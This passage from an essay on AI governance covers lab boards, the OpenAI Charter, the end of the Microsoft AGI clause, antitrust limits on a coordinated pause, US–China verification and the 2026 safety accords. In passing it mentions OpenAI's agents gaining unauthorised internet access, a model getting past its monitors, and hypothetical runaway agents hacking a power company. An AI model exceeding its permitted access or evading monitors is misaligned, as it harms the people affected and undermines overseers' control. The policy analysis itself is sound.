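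The difficulty is that the OpenAI Foundation and the company have mostly the same directors. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, only two of the Foundation's eleven directors aren't also on the company's board: Zico Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. The other nine have to consider only the mission when they discuss safety but also investors when they discuss sales, and releasing a model involves both. The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour speed. It will get additional shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias decisions about releases.

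The restructuring also weakened OpenAI's one promise about who would control AGI. OpenAI used to say that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The Foundation now has no special right over AGI, only its general powers over safety and the choice of directors.

The Charter fared better because the attorneys general required the company to adopt it as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this one of the "key concessions". The stop-and-assist clause therefore survived the restructuring, and OpenAI would have trouble discarding the Charter without breaking its agreement with the two states. This may partly explain why the Charter was still on OpenAI's website after Altman published principles that didn't mention the clause.

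*Not For Private Gain* points out that the clause would have to be in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation to bind the company legally, and it isn't. An attorney general trying to enforce the clause would have to overcome its vague trigger and persuade a court that a "principle" obliged OpenAI to help a rival.

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It said in 2023 that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose a majority of its directors. They have since chosen several, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Directors chosen by the Trust could replace a chief executive who ignored a safety commitment. However, Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that is still true now that the company is public, the Trust is weakest when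 a safety decision would cost shareholders a lot of money.

The Trust was also in place in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Either the trustees agreed with the change, or they couldn't or didn't want to prevent it. A body that protects a company's mission won't necessarily protect a particular promise, because directors may sincerely decide that the promise no longer serves the mission.

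### The contract that depended on AGI

A contract gives another party a financial reason to enforce its terms. For almost seven years, OpenAI had a contract with Microsoft whose terms depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the wording from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would have no commercial rights to AGI once OpenAI had built it, which left OpenAI free to keep AGI off the market if it thought that was best for humanity.

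The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is clear enough for a mission statement but too vague for a contract worth billions. A court would have to decide whether "most" work means most jobs, hours or wages, and whether a system that writes excellent legal briefs but can't do physical repairs meets the definition. OpenAI would gain a great deal by announcing AGI early, while Microsoft would gain by denying for as long as possible that it had been reached.

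In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial definition of AGI, according to documents that The Information reported on a year later. They would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can verify profits, but the definition referred to the ability to generate them, so the companies could still have disputed a forecast. The definition also had little to do with danger. A popular shopping assistant might earn $100 billion without being able to do most human work, while a model that could design weapons or run a laboratory might earn nothing because OpenAI had not released it.

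In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This was an improvement, since neither company could settle the question alone, but the experts would still have needed a definition that both companies accepted. The new terms also made the answer less important, because Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights at AGI but would no longer be denied access to AGI itself.

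On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced terms that no longer depend on whether AGI has been achieved. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that this ended the AGI clause. The companies had previously tried using a description, a profit figure and a panel to determine when AGI had been reached, but eventually chose fixed dates instead.

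A safety commitment that takes effect at "AGI" would be even harder to enforce, because the company making it would usually want to deny that it had reached AGI, and no counterparty like Microsoft would have billions of dollars at stake in proving otherwise. Microsoft and OpenAI's clause also ended without a breach, since the two companies could release each other by mutual agreement. The public might have benefited if OpenAI had kept AGI off the market, but it had no say because it was not a party to the contract.

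## Whether rivals may agree, and whether agreement can cross borders

OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite their AGI contract whenever both were willing. But if OpenAI and Anthropic signed a contract to delay AGI, a court might strike it down and make them pay damages, because they compete for the same customers. US antitrust law protects competition, so it treats a promise between competitors to supply less as suspect even if they have good reasons.

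### Why the law distrusts competitors who agree to do less

Suppose a town has two bakeries. If only one halves its output, its customers go to the other, but if both agree to do so, customers have no alternative and both bakeries can charge more without discussing prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 therefore forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade".

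Read literally, that would cover many ordinary contracts, so courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Two carmakers that share the cost of brake research, for example, might show that customers get better cars sooner. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing and limits on output, as automatically illegal, or illegal per se. Someone who sues over one of these must prove that the competitors agreed, but the competitors can't defend the agreement by giving their reasons for it.

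Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause closely resembles a limit on output, since rivals would promise one another not to build or sell anything new for a while. A court that saw it that way would rule against the companies without considering how dangerous their models were.

A safety purpose might not help much even under the rule of reason. In the 1970s, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers couldn't argue that their profession was an exception. Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept the same argument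 from AI companies.

He also gives the best reply, that AI may be different in kind. The possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from these companies, so a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only after a failed test. The harm to outsiders does less to set AI apart, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The companies would have to rely mainly on the size of the danger and would need evidence of it that a judge could follow.

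A company's lawyers may advise against agreeing to a pause with rivals even if they think they could win an antitrust case over it. The case could last for years, and companies that lost would owe three times the damage they had caused. If a court found that the pause had cost subscribers $1 billion, they would owe $3 billion. A friendly federal administration couldn't remove this risk, because state attorneys general and private customers can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

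### From separate restraint to a joint pause

The legal risk depends on how much the companies promise one another. The table starts with the safest form of coordination.

| Form | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company holds back separately | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Companies publish common standards | A shared test for dangerous cyber abilities, which each company uses as it sees fit | Usually low, but higher if the standard limits what members may sell |
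| Companies share information | A warning about a safety failure, or a training schedule | Low for the warning, much higher for the schedule |
| Companies pause together | A contract to stop training when any member's model fails a test | High, and possibly automatic illegality |

The safest form of coordination may also achieve the least. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this is because none could be confident that the others would follow.

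A company that announces it will slow down if its rivals do takes a greater legal risk than one that simply slows down, because the announcement looks like an offer. In 2006 the FTC settled a case accusing Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, of inviting a rival to collude. On a public call with investors, Valassis had described the terms on which it would stop competing so hard on price. A promise about safety is much easier to defend than one about prices, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer a company to hold back without conditions. Competition pushes companies toward conditional promises, because unconditional ones put them at the greatest disadvantage.

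Standards are fairly safe legally as long as they only describe how to measure something. If OpenAI and Google publish the same test, customers can compare their models more easily, which helps competition. If they also agree that nobody will release a model that scores above 80 on it, they have limited what customers can buy.

Information sharing is harder to classify. If one company tells the others how a model got past its monitors, they can all fix the same weakness and compete as before. If it tells them that its next model won't be ready until March, they know they can compete less hard until then. But a company that wants proof that its rivals have slowed down needs to know their schedules. An outside evaluator could reduce the problem by collecting the schedules and reporting only whether each company had kept its word.

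Felstead compares the versions of a full pause in *Coordinated Pausing* and finds that a contract between the companies carries the most legal risk. The arrangement is easier to defend if each company instead signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court could find an agreement between the companies despite the separate contracts. A pause works better if the companies commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish cheating, but these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Companies that made their pause vague enough to be legally safe would have trouble trusting it.

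### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed slowing down, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the companies agreed to slow development, mostly on the day Amodei's essay came out, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it. They say a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

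The plaintiffs may not favour faster AI. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if companies controlled safety through "private self-serving agreements". According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. In November, other plaintiffs sued mostly the same companies for developing AI too quickly.

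The subscribers will have trouble proving an agreement. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required an antitrust complaint to contain facts that suggest competitors agreed, because companies may behave alike for their own reasons. The subscribers have public statements by four rivals on one day, which is more than similar behaviour. But the executives endorsed a direction without settling how much anyone would slow down or when, and Hassabis wrote that the details still needed work. The delays that followed also had other explanations. OpenAI paused after a security breach and shelved a model that did badly in alignment tests.

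In early December the case was less than three months old, and courts often take longer than that to decide whether an antitrust complaint can proceed. The case may already have had some effect, since executives now have a reason to consult a lawyer before praising a rival's plan to slow down.

### Exemption, guidance or a legal requirement

Amodei had expected this kind of trouble. In his September essay he asked the government to mediate "or at least enable" discussions between the labs, and to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements, but that companies didn't need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work.

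Altman is right about most of what the companies have done so far. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave evaluators access and delayed training without needing a rival's agreement. His answer doesn't cover a joint pause, but neither does the waiver Amodei described, which would protect only conversations. Companies could use the waiver to design a pause, but they would need further legal protection before carrying it out.

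A waiver from the Justice Department would also leave the companies exposed, because it would only be a promise by federal officials not to sue, and the four subscribers could still sue. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies, which had argued that federal officials knew about and approved their scheme to raise petrol prices. The Court held that only the procedure set by Congress could give them immunity.

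Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, as it has for other purposes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Defense Production Act let competing suppliers of medical equipment coordinate under federal supervision, with a legal defence against antitrust claims. An exemption for AI could likewise require officials to attend meetings and limit discussion to a list of permitted subjects. Felstead wants protection for safety work but opposes a general exemption because companies might use safety meetings to discuss launch dates or prices.

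Guidance from the antitrust agencies would be quicker. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into what should replace them. Several respondents asked for protection for safety work between AI labs. New guidelines could describe a pause that the agencies would judge by the rule of reason. Courts wouldn't have to follow them, but judges and company lawyers take such documents seriously. In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance.

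Congress could also make an agreement unnecessary by ordering every frontier developer to stop at the same thresholds, which would avoid the antitrust problem because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely to happen soon. A law would also bind companies that don't want to slow down, whereas an exemption helps only those that already do. Until there is such a law, guidance seems the most useful thing the government could provide, particularly if it made clear that labs may warn one another about dangerous failures.

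### Why an American slowdown may not be enough

A federal law would still leave DeepSeek free to carry on in China. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear a slowdown would let China take the lead, as Chinese developers of downloadable models are closing the gap. If American companies had a three-month lead and slowed to half speed while Chinese companies kept their pace, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and be gone after six months. The lead might last somewhat longer if Chinese developers had less to copy.

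Anthropic accepted this point when it described the pause it would want to join. In a passage Felstead quotes, it asked for "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". With the best Chinese models only a few months behind, a pause could hardly meet that condition without Chinese developers.

Amodei put coordination with China last of his three steps, and in November he wrote that the United States should pursue it "while also holding the line on export controls". The aims conflict to some extent, because the United States would be asking China to limit its AI while refusing to sell it the chips to build more. But the controls also give American negotiators something to offer, and China would have less reason to negotiate if it had plenty of chips and a good chance of winning.

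Lifland thinks Amodei relies too much on what the United States can do alone. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could probably make the risks "very small", though he acknowledges that Amodei never says so explicitly. This reading is a little uncharitable, because Amodei used those words about building AI carefully in general and praised the White House's talks with China in the same essay. Still, nearly all of Amodei's detailed proposals in November concerned American law.

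They still disagree mainly about how much time is needed. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would help a great deal, while Lifland expects to need many years even if AI speeds up the safety research.

An American slowdown looks insufficient even by Amodei's estimate, though. He wants a year or two, but recent estimates put the American lead at three to seven months. Unreleased American models may make the true lead longer, and tighter export controls might extend it. Unless the lead reaches at least a year, Amodei also needs China to slow down. Lifland needs that under almost any assumption about the lead.

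### What inspectors would have to see

Neither country is likely to slow down just because the other promises to, so each would need a way to check. Very large training runs are the easiest to detect. Suppose a treaty bans runs of more than 10^27 operations, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A developer with 100,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the limit, and one with 1,000 chips would need 79 years. The 100,000 chips would use more than 100 megawatts of electricity, enough for a small city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment that a site of this size needs, and inspectors can count the chips that enter it.

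An observer who can see a data centre still can't tell what its chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to spot, because a model in training spends much of its time writing answers, just as it does for customers. ChatGPT continued to run throughout OpenAI's September pause, so a Chinese official watching OpenAI's buildings by satellite probably wouldn't have noticed the pause.

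Inspectors would therefore need to examine internal records of what each group of chips had been used for. They could compare these with the electricity used, the number of customers served and the finished models. Chips could also keep a tamper-resistant log of their own use, but both governments would have to trust whoever designed the chips.

Some promises would need even closer inspection. A waiting period would require inspectors to follow what researchers did with each new model. A limit on capability would be harder still to verify, because a developer could submit one model for testing and hide a better one. Important discoveries may also come from small experiments, which satellites and electricity meters would not detect.

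Inspection would raise problems of secrecy and trust. An inspector who can confirm that Anthropic isn't training a model might also learn how Anthropic trains models. China could rely on METR's reports instead of sending its own people, but it has little reason to trust an American organisation that lets Anthropic redact them. American officials would have at least as much reason to doubt a Chinese evaluator.

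A treaty may therefore have to use cruder rules than a domestic law. A US regulator could require safety work suited to each model, because it could send in staff and demand documents. Two rival governments might do better with a limit on the number of chips in each building. The number of chips would be a poor measure of danger, but each side could tell whether the other was complying.

### What companies and governments have signed

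The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is an American document that uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should put in place:

1. Controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other people's systems.
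2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company deals with them.

The accord's structure would be a sensible way to carry out a commitment about AGI, but the accord contains no such commitment. It sets no capability threshold and no condition for release, so a company could pass every audit while doubling its speed of development. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties.

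The accord is easy to defend under antitrust law because each company mostly promises to supervise itself. The exception is a promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump's signature doesn't protect those meetings from antitrust law, just as officials' approval didn't protect the oil companies, so the participants would be wise to discuss only testing methods and safety failures.

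Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, lists France and Canada among the countries and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. They promised to warn one another about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the company. The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so the agreement can't solve the problem of a rival that carries on. It does give companies and governments in several countries a reason to work out how to report incidents.

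Of these agreements, only the one Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Washington in late September includes China. It set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that both governments published nearly the same sentence about the channel, except that the White House wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI". In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but some experts thought the new contacts could keep problems from escalating.

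Such a channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If runaway American agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think Washington had ordered an attack, and American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened. But the public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify a call. One uncertain case occurred only days before the summit, when OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised internet access.

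The channel also places no limit on what either country may build. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 but didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. When they did, they counted launchers that each side could see from satellites. Trump seems in no hurry to go further on AI. When he agreed to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

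After a further meeting in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That restricts how armies use AI but not what developers train. Before the meeting, Bessent had also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could matter more to developers in the long run, because the two countries can't agree on a limit until they can measure the same thing.
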